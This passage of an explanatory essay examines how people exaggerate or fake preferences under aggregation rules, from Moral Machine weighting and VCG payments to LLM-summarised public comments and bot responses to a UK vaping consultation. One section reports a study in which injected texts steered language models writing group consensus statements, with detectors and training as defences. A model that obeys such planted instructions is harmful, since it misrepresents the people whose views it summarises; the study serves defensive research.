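For his lie about emoji to work, the eleventh rater had to claim far more weight than anyone else, which a developer could prevent by giving everyone the same total. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show that people can gain by lying even then. They examine a 2018 proposal by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues to estimate each participant's weights from Moral Machine data and average them. The Moral Machine is an online project in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

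In Feffer and colleagues' model, the population is split into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. The squares of each person's reported weights must add up to 1, the same kind of limit as a fixed budget of credits in quadratic voting. People therefore can't inflate all their weights at once, but they can shift weight between features or reverse the signs.

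The minority does badly even when everyone is honest. The table applies Feffer and colleagues' formulas to a minority of 30%.

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Disputed cases the minority wins if all are honest | Disputed cases the minority wins if both groups are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 28% | 0% |
| One half | 26% | 0% |
| Five sixths | 13% | 0% |

The last column is zero because the majority can cancel out any report the minority makes. Suppose the majority cares only about the number of lives saved, and the minority only about protecting pedestrians. Their honest reports are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weighted average is (0.7, 0.3), so pedestrians get some protection. But the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to put pedestrians at risk. The average then becomes (0.63, 0), and the car considers only the number of lives. The minority can't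 do better by changing its report, because its honest report is already its best reply.

When the two groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, no pair of reports is stable, because at least one group can always gain by changing its report. With a minority of 45%, this happens if the groups disagree on more than about 70% of cases.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if they all know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. That would be hard to know in a survey of millions of strangers, and the paper gives no evidence that Moral Machine participants behaved this way. This information would be easier to get in a small consultation where everyone knows the two camps.

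Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to lie in this model. But the majority would then win every disputed case even when everyone was honest, so the minority would be no better off than when weights are averaged and people lie.

### Settling each question by a vote or a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof rules by describing a model by its effects on people instead of its internal parameters. Their measure, called impact, has one number for each feature, which is how much more of that feature the model's choices deliver than coin tosses would. A person's benefit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

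One family of strategyproof rules is voting by issues, where each question the model will face is a separate issue. The developer records which of two answers each person prefers and ignores how strongly. Extra support for an answer must never make the model less likely to give it. These rules are strategyproof for the same reason as majority rule on two options.

The other rule is random dictatorship, which picks one person's ballot at random. Drawing a new person for every question gives everyone the same average benefit. Feffer and colleagues point out that a 30% minority would then win 30% of disputed cases, more than it gets from averaging honest feedback. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a developer can build this random draw into a single model that varies its answers, though in some cases the model can only approximate it.

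Both rules ignore how much people care. If nine people would each gain 1 from a decision and one person would lose 20, a random dictator approves it nine times in ten, for an average total loss of 9.9. Rejecting it would cause no loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a few people feel strongly and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, random dictatorship can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible benefit.

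They also calculated the results for four sets of real choices, about kidney patients, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible benefit, because none of the four populations had a small group with much stronger feelings than an opposing majority. Still, some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers would have been worse off than with random answers. The same was true under the utilitarian rule and ordinary pooled training. These calculations treat the recorded choices as honest.

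Random dictatorship also requires the developer to fix each person's chance of selection in advance. If that chance depends on how many comparisons a person submits, an organised group can increase its influence by submitting more. A developer who collects feedback from the public would have to limit how much each person's comparisons count and stop people from opening several accounts.

### Limiting the gain instead of removing it

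Kim and colleagues accept that people may gain by lying and try to limit that gain. Their method uses pooled comparisons and needs no information about who belongs to which group. For each option, it finds the rival that the largest number of people prefer to it. The share of people who favour the option over that rival is an upper limit on the share who could have it as their first choice. The method selects each option with a probability proportional to this upper limit.

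Suppose 40% of people rank three options in the order A, B, C, 35% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, B, A. The largest possible shares of first choices are 40% for A, 60% for B and 25% for C, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. A's supporters can exaggerate their preference for A over B by ranking B last.

| Reports | Ordinary training that always picks the highest score | Kim and colleagues' method |
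|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | B | A 32%, B 48%, C 20% |
| A's supporters rank B last | A | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |

Under ordinary training, the lie replaces B with A altogether. Under the new method, it raises A's chance by only eight percentage points, and also raises the chance of C, which A's supporters like least. A's supporters can't push B's chance below 35%, because B's supporters still prefer it to everything else. Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's chance above (1 + w)/2. For A's supporters that limit is 70%, but a tighter version of the bound lowers it to exactly 40% here.

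Kim and colleagues tested the new method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and simulated one group misreporting. On average, the group raised its favourite's chance by 6.1 percentage points under ordinary training, but by less than 0.1 points under a version of the method that leans slightly towards widely preferred films.

Proportional selection often picks films that most people don't prefer. People preferred the basic version's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues also say that their guarantee doesn't remove an individual's incentive to misreport. The guarantee concerns only first choices, so it doesn't protect someone who cares unusually strongly about avoiding a particular option.

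### Have real raters done this?

No published study appears to have found raters or organised users exaggerating their preferences to change what a model learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but cite no case of it. The film experiment used real rankings but simulated the manipulation. There is proof that people can have an incentive to exaggerate, but no direct evidence that they have done so or that a deployed model has changed as a result.

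Many raters may have little reason to exaggerate. A contractor paid to compare answers usually has instructions to follow and no personal stake. People who click a feedback button may care more about how the chatbot behaves, but, as in any large consultation, one person has almost no influence unless they are part of an organised group. Stakeholders who know that a model will make decisions about them have a stronger motive to exaggerate.

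Exaggeration would also be hard to spot. It makes a rater's answers more consistent, so quality checks that look for inconsistent answers would probably miss it.

Researchers could test whether exaggerated feedback sways a model by using payments to assign subjects their preferences, as in the Karlsruhe and Milan experiments, and letting them train a small model together. They could then retrain the model on honest choices to see whether any exaggeration had changed the model.

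## What changes when language models read the submissions or write them?

Instead of asking residents to rate importance from 0 to 10, the council could ask them to write what they think of the bus lane. A language model would then summarize thousands of comments in a page of findings for the councillors. The summary would still give some concerns more space than others, and residents could tailor their comments to get more space for their own concerns. They could also have a language model write the comments for them.

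### Weight without a formula

Suppose Cal sends one sentence and Ana sends 60 words supporting the lane, while Ben writes 400 words against it, mentions parking five times and calls the plan devastating. The model receives the comments as one long text, with an instruction to summarise residents' main concerns. It writes the summary one word at a time, and any part of the text can affect each word. Ben wrote more than four-fifths of the text, so the summary may well put parking first, although two of the three residents want the lane.

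Ben's long comment gives the model more reasons to draw on. Repetition can make parking look like a common complaint, especially if the model loses track of who wrote what. Emotional wording may matter too, because models learn from human writing, and people tend to save words like "devastating" for things they care about. The lane does matter most to Ben, so a model that picks up these signals might come closer to the truth than a show of hands. But Cal, who hardly cares, could send the same signals by writing another 400 words.

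Beth Noveck, who trains public servants to consult the public, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that automated summaries of public input are not neutral, because they determine what an institution learns and what gets left out. Ben could calculate how his rating affected the result of a scoring formula, but neither he nor the council can easily tell whether a summary put parking first because of his reasons, his word count or his tone.

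No known test varies only how strongly people word a view and measures how much of the summary goes to that view. A researcher could run one by having a model summarize the same comments many times, changing only how strongly one of them is worded.

Research on news may hint at how language models change the tone of submissions they summarize. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares articles with summaries made by AI web browsers. Depending on the topic, the browsers toned down anger in 51% to 63% of cases and general negativity in 25% to 55%. When a summary was more frightening than its article, it was usually because the browser had dropped cautious phrases and stated a threat more directly.

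If models treat public comments the same way, they might soften Ben's "devastating" to "some residents raised concerns" and turn a careful remark that the lane might delay ambulances into a definite warning. Strong language would then be an unreliable way to exaggerate. But the browser figures can't settle this, because they measure tone rather than share of the summary, and they come from news articles rather than pleas to a council.

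An organiser can make some of the weights explicit again. *REFER* (2025) describes a series of prompts that have a model work out how common each opinion is, write the summary, compare it with those frequencies, and correct it. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) instead describes a method that first selects a smaller set of opinions covering the range of topics and sentiments, so that majority views do not crowd out the rest when the model writes the summary.

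If the council counts opinions, Ben gains little by writing 400 words, but the summary ignores how much each resident cares. Counting also makes it more useful to send several comments than one long one.

### Submissions aimed at the model

Some systems draft a statement that a whole group can accept. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the company tested in Britain with groups of about five people. Members write their opinions, the system drafts several statements, and members criticise the leading draft before the system revises it. The system chooses between drafts by predicting how each member would rank them and combining the predicted rankings. Each member therefore gets one ranking, however much they write, but their words affect both the drafts and the predictions.

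Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested how much one dishonest participant could change what a model writes. The experiment used real opinions on 62 policy questions from DeepMind's study and replaced one opinion in each group with a text designed to steer the model. Seven small language models wrote consensus statements from the original and altered sets, and a classifier labelled each statement as for the policy, against it or ambiguous. Gudiño-Rosero measured how often the label changed, counting only cases where the original statement had matched the majority view.

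For one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Gudiño-Rosero added defences one at a time:

| Defences in place | Statements whose stance changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that removes suspicious submissions | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus structured records of the remaining opinions | 41.6% |
| Both of these, plus training to follow the majority | 20.2% |

A structured record has a label for the person's position and a short list of their reasons in another model's words. The training rewarded the model for listing every participant's position and working out the majority position before writing.

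The detector caught more than 99% of the adversarial texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still changed. A likely cause is that the model was bad at working out what the remaining participants wanted, since most of the changes can't have come from texts that the detector had already removed. That would explain why training the model to count helped so much. A drawback of the defences is that, even when nobody had tampered with the opinions, the fully defended model took a different stance from the ordinary one in about 15% of cases.

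Closely divided groups were the most vulnerable. A text promoting the policy turned an ambiguous original statement into a supportive one in 79% of cases, compared with 58% for a statement that had opposed the policy. Nearly every model also moved more readily towards positions in the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence from the United Kingdom.

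Emotional appeals changed fewer statements than texts phrased as instructions. This doesn't show how a sincere but emotional comment would fare, because all the adversarial texts were meant to take over the model's task and replace its rule. Someone who exaggerates only tries to get more weight under the existing rule.

Structured records could also help against ordinary exaggeration, since a label and a list of reasons leave out most of Ben's repetition and strong language. But they lose nuance, as Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges, and the majority rule in these tests ignored importance. The tests also didn't include the later stages of the Habermas Machine, in which members could notice and reject a statement that misrepresented them. Thousands of residents whose comments go into a summary for councillors don't get that chance.

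### When an assistant fills in the form

Exaggerating takes no skill when a council just adds up ratings, but under more complicated rules people miss chances to gain by misreporting. In the Karlsruhe laboratory, no student found the false budget proposals that would have helped them under the normalised median. An AI assistant that knew the rule and had a good guess about the other proposals could almost instantly check all 5,151 ways to divide 100 units among three projects in whole numbers.

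*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models misreport their preferences when they might gain from it. Five AI agents played applicants for five places, described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Each agent had a true order of preference but could submit a different ranking. The agents knew the matching rule and everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played 100 rounds in every combination of rule, setting and preferences.

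The Boston rule, which the city once used to assign school places, rewards false rankings. It permanently assigns places based on first choices before it considers second choices. An applicant rejected by a popular school may therefore find her second choice full, so she may do better to rank a realistic school first. Under deferred acceptance, places stay provisional until the end and can still go to applicants with higher priority, so trying for a popular school first does no harm. An adjusted version of deferred acceptance, called EADA, cancels applications that blocked someone else without helping the person who made them. It can give applicants better places overall, but it sometimes rewards a false ranking.

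In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in random order. Top trading cycles lets them exchange their priorities at different schools. Both are strategyproof for applicants, as is deferred acceptance.

| Rule | Can a false ranking help? | Honest rankings by AI agents | Honest rankings by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
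| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Top trading cycles | No | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| EADA | Yes | 87% | About 70% |
| Boston | Yes | Lowest of the five | Widespread misreporting |

(The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from two sets of preferences in which EADA could reward a false ranking.)

Under the Boston rule, agents that misreported usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, few gained and many ended up with a worse place. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rule or overthought it. Several agents could misreport in the same round, so some of the gains and losses may have come from other agents' false rankings.

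The agents' explanations sometimes named the rule and its best strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. The agents had presumably learned both from published research. Hoshino and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because an organiser who publicly explains why honesty is the best strategy under a rule may be advising future AI agents as well as people. A published guide to exploiting a rule would reach those agents in the same way.

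The experiment is only indirect evidence about importance ratings, because the agents ranked places and never said how much anything mattered to them. They usually followed the best strategy when it didn't depend on what others did. Under the simple sum, that strategy is to write the top number, so an agent whose only goal is the best outcome for its user would probably do so. An assistant might not write the top number if it or its user values honesty.

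A fixed budget of points is more like the Boston rule, because people can gain by giving up on a favourite that can't win and backing an option that might. The agents did this well when they knew everyone's preferences. An assistant helping with a real consultation would have to rely on polls, past results and published comments, so its advice would backfire more often. But GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

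Even mediocre advice could matter if thousands of people received it. If many residents ask the same assistant, they may all exaggerate in the same way without anyone organising them. They could also all move their points away from the same proposal because it seemed likely to pass, and so cause it to fail.

An assistant may instead make people sound as if they care less. *DOCKET* (2026) compares claims in comments that GPT-5 mini wrote on 558 sets of proposed American regulations with claims in comments from the public:

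| What the claim asked the agency to do | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Drop it (outright opposition) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Adopt it (support) | 2.2% | 12.2% |

(The rest offered information or asked for an exemption.)

GPT-5 mini based 60.3% of its claims on points of procedure and 0.8% on personal experience, while people based 15.7% of theirs on procedure. The model worked from a plain prompt, so it would presumably write a stronger objection for someone who insisted on one. If Ben casually asked for a comment on the bus lane, he might get a polite request for adjustments, while a more demanding neighbour would get a fierce letter. An aggregator that inferred importance from wording would then partly measure how people use their assistants.

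### The British vaping consultation

Someone can send many submissions instead of making one more forceful. From October to December 2023, the UK government asked the public about raising the smoking age and restricting vapes. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The health department judged that 90,835 of them, or 76%, came from automated programs, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

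Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the false responses for the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that nearly all of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The news site Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives Maani and Gilmore's estimate that 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions if the department had counted every response. Among the genuine respondents who answered the question, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% did not.

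The sender used far more false responses than necessary. On those percentages, about 17,000 would have been enough to cancel out the supporters' lead.

The false responses were easy to spot. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses, and their answers did not fit the order in which the form presents its questions to a person. All of them contained only ticked boxes. Maani and Gilmore do not say what technology produced them. The *Guardian* called the senders AI bots, but a simple script could have ticked the boxes. A language model could write a different comment for each false respondent, which would remove the most obvious sign of duplication.

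Nobody knows who sent the responses. They were a large attempt to change the department's decision, but the department removed them before deciding, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

### Why extra voices work like extra weight

The vaping consultation asked people whether they agreed, not how much they cared, so the false responses did not exaggerate anyone's stated importance. In a weighted sum, though, they would have had the same effect as a heavier weight. In the original bus lane example, Ana and Cal support the lane with ratings of 3 and 1, and Ben opposes it with a 5, so it fails by one point. If Ana answers under two names and gives an honest 3 each time, the sum becomes 3 + 3 + 1 − 5 = +2 and the lane passes. A single rating of 6 would have had the same effect, but neither of her 3s looks exaggerated, and an upper limit on ratings would not stop her.

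A points budget doesn't stop her either, because she gets another 100 points for each name she uses, just as duplicate accounts can bring extra credits under quadratic voting. So she no longer has to take points from one proposal to support another.

Even majority rule on two options is strategyproof only if each person casts a single ballot. If the council ignores importance, the lane passes by two votes to one, but Ben can defeat it by voting under two extra names. A median is also safe only until false participants outnumber the people on the other side of it.

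In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns, but many of the people who sent them may have sincerely agreed with a text someone else had written. Discarding every duplicate would ignore their views, but if duplicates all count, campaigners have a reason to produce more.

### Changing who counts

An organiser can shift the result even when every participant is real and honest. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identifies three decisions that allow this: whom to include, how to measure their values, and how to combine them.

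If the council counts only Ana, Ben and Cal, its bus lane fails by one point. If it also counts Fay, a passenger from the next district who honestly rates the lane at 2 in favour, the lane passes by one. The council could also change the result by asking about punctual buses instead of lost parking spaces, or by giving people who live on the street twice the weight of others. The organisers of the heart-transplant exercise apparently made this kind of choice when they gave small and large groups of respondents equal weight.

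Language models make it possible to do this less visibly, by changing the instructions. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarised the same court opinions from the viewpoint of different participants, such as a judge, a prosecutor or the defence. The role affected both what the summaries included and how they were worded. A council might therefore get different priorities from the same comments if it told a model to read them "as a transport planner" rather than as a shopkeeper.

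Baum does not think all such changes are wrong. The campaign for women's suffrage, for example, changed election results by changing who could vote. GCRI therefore treats whom to count as an ethical question, which no rule for combining reports can settle.

The British government also made choices of this kind. It asked respondents whether they had links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed that they did. It summarised their views but did not consider them when it set policy, citing its treaty obligation to protect health policy from the industry. This made little difference on disposable vapes, since 64% of those who answered also supported restrictions. The government did not ask about links to the vaping industry, although it knew vape retailers had replied.

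The department's decision to discard 90,835 responses mattered far more, because it reversed the apparent balance of opinion. The published signs of automation support that decision, but the department declined to release the technical data behind it. Bot Mutiny reports that Maani and Gilmore therefore could not check the classification. An official who can discard three-quarters of the responses without outside checks has as much power over the apparent result as the person who sent the false ones.

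## Which other ways of asking resist exaggeration, and what do they cost?

Vote budgets and quadratic voting limit how much importance one person can claim in total. An organiser can also charge people for changing the result, ignore extreme answers, judge concern by what people do, check what they report, or give stated importance less influence. Nearly all these methods assume that nobody answers twice, so they need identity checks too.

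### Charging people for changing the result

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule charges people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed versions of it separately between 1961 and 1973. For a yes-or-no proposal, each person reports their gain or loss in money, and the proposal passes if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the result pays what the change costs the others, according to the others' own reports.

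Suppose the bus lane is worth 3 euros to Ana and 1 euro to Cal, and would cost Ben 5 euros.

| | All three are honest | Ana claims 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 − 5 + 1 = −1 | 10 − 5 + 1 = +6 |
| Result | The lane fails | The lane passes |
| Who changed the result | Ben, because the others total +4 | Ana, because the others total −4 |
| Payment | Ben pays 4 | Ana pays 4 |
| Effect on the person who pays | Ben avoids a loss of 5, so he is 1 better off | Ana gets something worth 3, so she is 1 worse off |

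Ana can't change the price she faces. Ben and Cal together report a loss of 4, so she can either have the lane for 4 euros or go without it and pay nothing. She gains from the lane only if it is worth more than 4 euros to her, and an honest report makes it pass in exactly those cases. VCG is therefore strategyproof, and it makes the utilitarian decision when people are honest. Kikuchi and Koriyama's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it covers only rules without payments.

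Ben's 4 euros can't go to Ana and Cal, because they would then have a reason to increase his bill. If they split it equally, Ana could report 3.90 instead of 3. The lane would still fail, but Ben would pay 4.90 and her share would rise from 2 euros to 2.45. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) cites a proof that no rule for public projects can be both efficient and strategyproof while keeping all the money within the group. It adds that no other rule of the same type can avoid a deficit while always collecting no more than VCG and sometimes less.

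The payments can exceed the benefit of a better decision. In this example, honest reports spare the residents a combined loss of 1 euro, but Ben pays 4 euros. If nobody put that money to good use, the three would have been better off with the lane.

VCG also measures importance by what people can pay. If Ben can't risk paying more than 2 euros, he has to report a loss of only 2. The total is then +2 and the lane passes, even though he cares about it as much as before.

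Another weakness is collusion. If Ana and Cal both claim 6, the total is +7. Removing either claim would leave it at +1, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays anything. They don't need to trust each other, because neither could gain by breaking the agreement. In 1979, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule of this type can prevent collusion, even if only one pair of people can collude. Ana could also get the same effect alone by answering under a second name. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) describes both problems in electricity markets.

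Collusion may be less of a problem in auctions. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion substantially reduces the benefit from VCG only when the colluding groups are large. But bidders compete for items, while everyone shares the same bus lane, so collusion between just two of its supporters can be a problem.

In *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (2011), Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber tested whether people take such opportunities. They had 80 people, in groups of five, vote on four proposals in each of ten rounds. One proposal would have taken 20 points from each of three members and given 40 to each of the other two, so it should have passed. The three could block it without paying anything if they all reported −60, the lowest number allowed. Members knew one another's values, but there was little sign of collusion when they couldn't communicate,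 even after several rounds. When people with the same interests could chat online, they began to collude, and did so more as the rounds went on. A bus users' association with a newsletter is in a similar position to the groups that could chat.

Researchers have also begun to apply VCG to machine learning. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers systems that learn from people's choices between options. It cites earlier work on numerical feedback in which the payments encourage honesty only in the long run, as the system gathers data.

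### When people don't see that honesty pays

Many people give false reports under VCG even when they have nothing to gain. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac found far less honesty than they had expected (*Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, 2000). Fewer than 10% of the reports in that experiment were honest, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, 2018). Gantner and colleagues add that the subjects didn't become more honest with experience.

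Mori and Kawagoe (2001) explain that in any particular case, some false report does just as well as the truth. When Ben and Cal are honest, Ana gets the same result from any number below 4, so she could write 0 or 3.50 for years without learning that 3 is the safest choice. Mori and Kawagoe gave some subjects detailed tables of what they would earn from each combination of reports. Homma and colleagues report that this raised the honest share from 16% to 47%.

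*Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) examines a related weakness of many strategyproof rules, which have stable outcomes besides the honest one. The false 6s from Ana and Cal are an example, because nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Gantner and colleagues report that in this experiment, groups reached the outcome predicted for honest people 50% of the time under VCG and 81% of the time under a similar rule without other stable outcomes.

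Homma and colleagues compared VCG with voluntary contributions, a simpler method in which a project goes ahead if people's offers cover its cost. Pairs who knew each other's values were better off overall with voluntary contributions. The working paper found that VCG led to the right decision more often, but the journal version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports no significant difference. Still, misreporting doesn't always ruin the result. Homma and colleagues cite another experiment in which VCG was the most efficient of five ways to provide a public good.

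Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee may mean little if people can't understand the rule and lie because they distrust it. They reply that hospitals adopted kidney-exchange algorithms whose details clinicians don't understand. But a hospital may adopt an algorithm because of its results and still misreport to it.

### Taking the middle answer

Taking the median of people's answers protects against exaggeration without payments. Suppose five residents say what share of a street budget should go to trees, and their answers are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. The median is 30% and the mean is 34%. If the last resident writes 100% instead of 70%, the mean rises to 40% but the median stays at 30%. The resident who answered 20% can move the median only by writing a number above 30%, which would move it further from what she wants.

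*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) uses the example of an ox at an English fair. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors had guessed its weight, and that their median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would have made the average far too high but left the median unchanged. Dietrich and List point out that a median also works with ordered answers such as "slightly", "fairly" and "very important". To average those answers, the organiser would first have to decide how many points each is worth.

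A median resists extreme answers because it doesn't depend on how far they are from the middle. In the bus lane example, the honest ratings are −5, +1 and +3. Their median is +1, so the lane passes, as it would by majority vote. But Ben's strong objection counts no more than a mild one would.

People also don't learn to be honest under median rules. In the experiments in Milan and Karlsruhe, only about a fifth of reports under those rules were honest.

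### Dividing 100% among several issues

Medians become harder to use when people divide 100% among several issues, as they do when they set the weights for a score. Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ines say how much weight the council should give to buses, parking and cycling:

| | Buses | Parking | Cycling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Hugo | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Ines | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
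| Median of the three | 50% | 50% | 10% | 110% |
| Moving-phantom result | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |

The medians total 110%, and scaling them down could give people a new way to gain by lying, as it did in Karlsruhe. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) instead adds imaginary voters, called phantoms. There is one more phantom than there are real voters. On every issue, the phantoms' numbers start at 0% and rise on a fixed schedule. As they rise, the organiser keeps taking the median of the real and phantom numbers for each issue, and stops when the medians total 100%.

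In the version used for the table, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise, and they stop at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The seven numbers for buses are then 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so the median is 40%.

If Ines exaggerates by asking for 100% for buses, the result doesn't change. If Gita asks for 100% for cycling, the result becomes 50% for buses, 25% for parking and 25% for cycling. The sum of the differences between the result and her true ideal rises from 80 points to 100.

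Her failed lie shows how the proof works. If the phantoms stay still, the lie lowers the parking result from 40% to 20%, further from the 50% she wants, and changes nothing else. The results now total only 80%, so the phantoms must rise until they have added 20 points. Even if all 20 points went where she wanted them, they would only offset the 20 points lost from parking. But 10 of them go to buses, which she wants at 0%. Freeman and colleagues prove that under any moving-phantom rule, no false report can bring the result closer to a person's ideal, as measured by this total difference.

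The version of the moving-phantom rule in the table gives honest people the weights they could otherwise get only by exaggerating skilfully on an ordinary rating form. Suppose each person can rate each issue from 0 to 1, and the council sets the weights in proportion to the totals. Strategic residents give 1 to any issue that would otherwise get less weight than they want and 0 to any that would get more. Gita then rates the three issues 0, 1 and 1, Hugo rates them 1, 1 and 0, and Ines rates them 1, 0 and 0. The totals are 2, 2 and 1, which again gives weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Freeman and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when everyone using the rating form exaggerates perfectly.

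It also protects minorities. If six people want all the weight on buses, three want it all on parking and one wants it all on cycling, the result is 60%, 30% and 10%. But *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no strategyproof rule can always both divide the weight this way and avoid results that could be improved for one person without hurting anyone else.

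Cembrano and colleagues measure a person's benefit by how much the result overlaps with that person's ideal division. With m issues, the best possible total benefit can be as much as (√m + 1)/2 times what a proportional rule achieves, even if people are honest. That is 1.5 times with four issues and twice with nine. Cembrano and colleagues introduce a moving-phantom rule that never does worse than this and gives at least as high a total as every other known strategyproof and proportional rule. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found strategyproof rules outside the moving-phantom family but showed that they have the same limits on fairness, so looking outside the family may not help much.

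These guarantees assume that people care about the weights themselves, but most stakeholders care about the decisions that follow. Suppose the council uses the weights to choose between two street plans, P and Q, that are equally good for buses. Plan Q scores 3 points higher than plan P on cycling and 2 points lower on parking.

| Weights | Plan Q's lead over plan P | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| After honest reports (40%, 40%, 20%) | 0.2 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 | P |
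| After Gita asks for 100% for cycling (50%, 25%, 25%) | 0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25 | Q |
| Gita's true weights (0%, 50%, 50%) | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5 | Q is better for her |

Gita's lie moves the weights further from her ideal but gets her the plan she prefers. Similarly, a moving-phantom rule would not make honesty the best strategy for a heart patient who cares more about getting a transplant than about the published weights.

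Dietrich and List use a stricter definition of manipulation, under which Gita's lie succeeds even before the council chooses a plan. She understated her concern about parking, which moved the cycling weight from 20% to 25%, closer to her ideal of 50%. They prove that whenever a report on one issue can affect the result on another, someone can sometimes move a result in their favour this way. Weights that must total 100% always affect one another. Dietrich and List also show that, for three or more linked issues, no rule can prevent such manipulation while accepting any consistent set of answers, producing consistent results and treating all people and all answers equally. An organiser can avoid the problem by taking a separate median for each issue, but the results may then be inconsistent with one another.

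### Time, effort and money as evidence

An organiser can look at what people give up for an issue instead of what they say about it. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, mention donations, volunteering and attendance at rallies. They think people are more likely to be honest when expressing strong feelings requires a sacrifice. Even speaking up in a committee can carry a risk, because a member who insists on something unimportant may look foolish later.

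Suppose the council listens only to residents who attend a long evening meeting, and Ana, Ben and Cal each think that attending would raise their chance of getting their way by 50 percentage points. Attending is worth 1.5 to Ana, 2.5 to Ben and 0.5 to Cal. If each of them values a free evening at 2, only Ben attends, and the council learns that he cares more about the lane than the other two do.

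But people's time isn't equally scarce. If Ben works evenings and would lose 4 by attending, while Cal is retired and would lose only 0.2, Ben stays away and Cal goes. The council then hears only from Cal, who cares least. Donations have the same problem, because a wealthy resident gives up less by donating 50 euros than a poor one does.

If only people who care come forward, their views can be more useful than a full set of rankings. Abramowitz and colleagues, like Abbaszadeh and colleagues, judge a decision by its total distance from the voters. With two options, rankings alone can lead to a total three times the minimum, but the total is at most twice the minimum if the organiser hears only from people at least twice as far from one option as from the other. This result assumes that people who stay silent don't feel strongly, but Ben might be silent only because he has to work.

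The American transplant system shows who benefits when extra effort improves a person's chances. Patients may register at several hospitals if they can pay for repeated medical tests and travel quickly, sometimes by private jet. Anagnostides and colleagues found that only 2.16% of heart candidates registered at more than one between 2010 and 2024, but 80% of them received a transplant, compared with 73% of the others. Earlier research they cite found that such patients were more likely to be young, white and college-educated. The two groups also differed medically, so the extra registrations may not explain the whole gap.

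Waiting is a poor signal of need when people can't safely wait. The current heart transplant rules give some priority to patients who have waited longer, which encourages hospitals to register them early. Yet among the most urgent candidates who died on the list, nearly 14% died within a week of joining it.

Costly signals also waste resources. A VCG payment can fund something else, but the time people spend proving that they care is lost. A signal also stops showing how much someone cares once it takes little effort to send, as has happened with long letters now that a language model can write them.

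### Audits and scores for honesty

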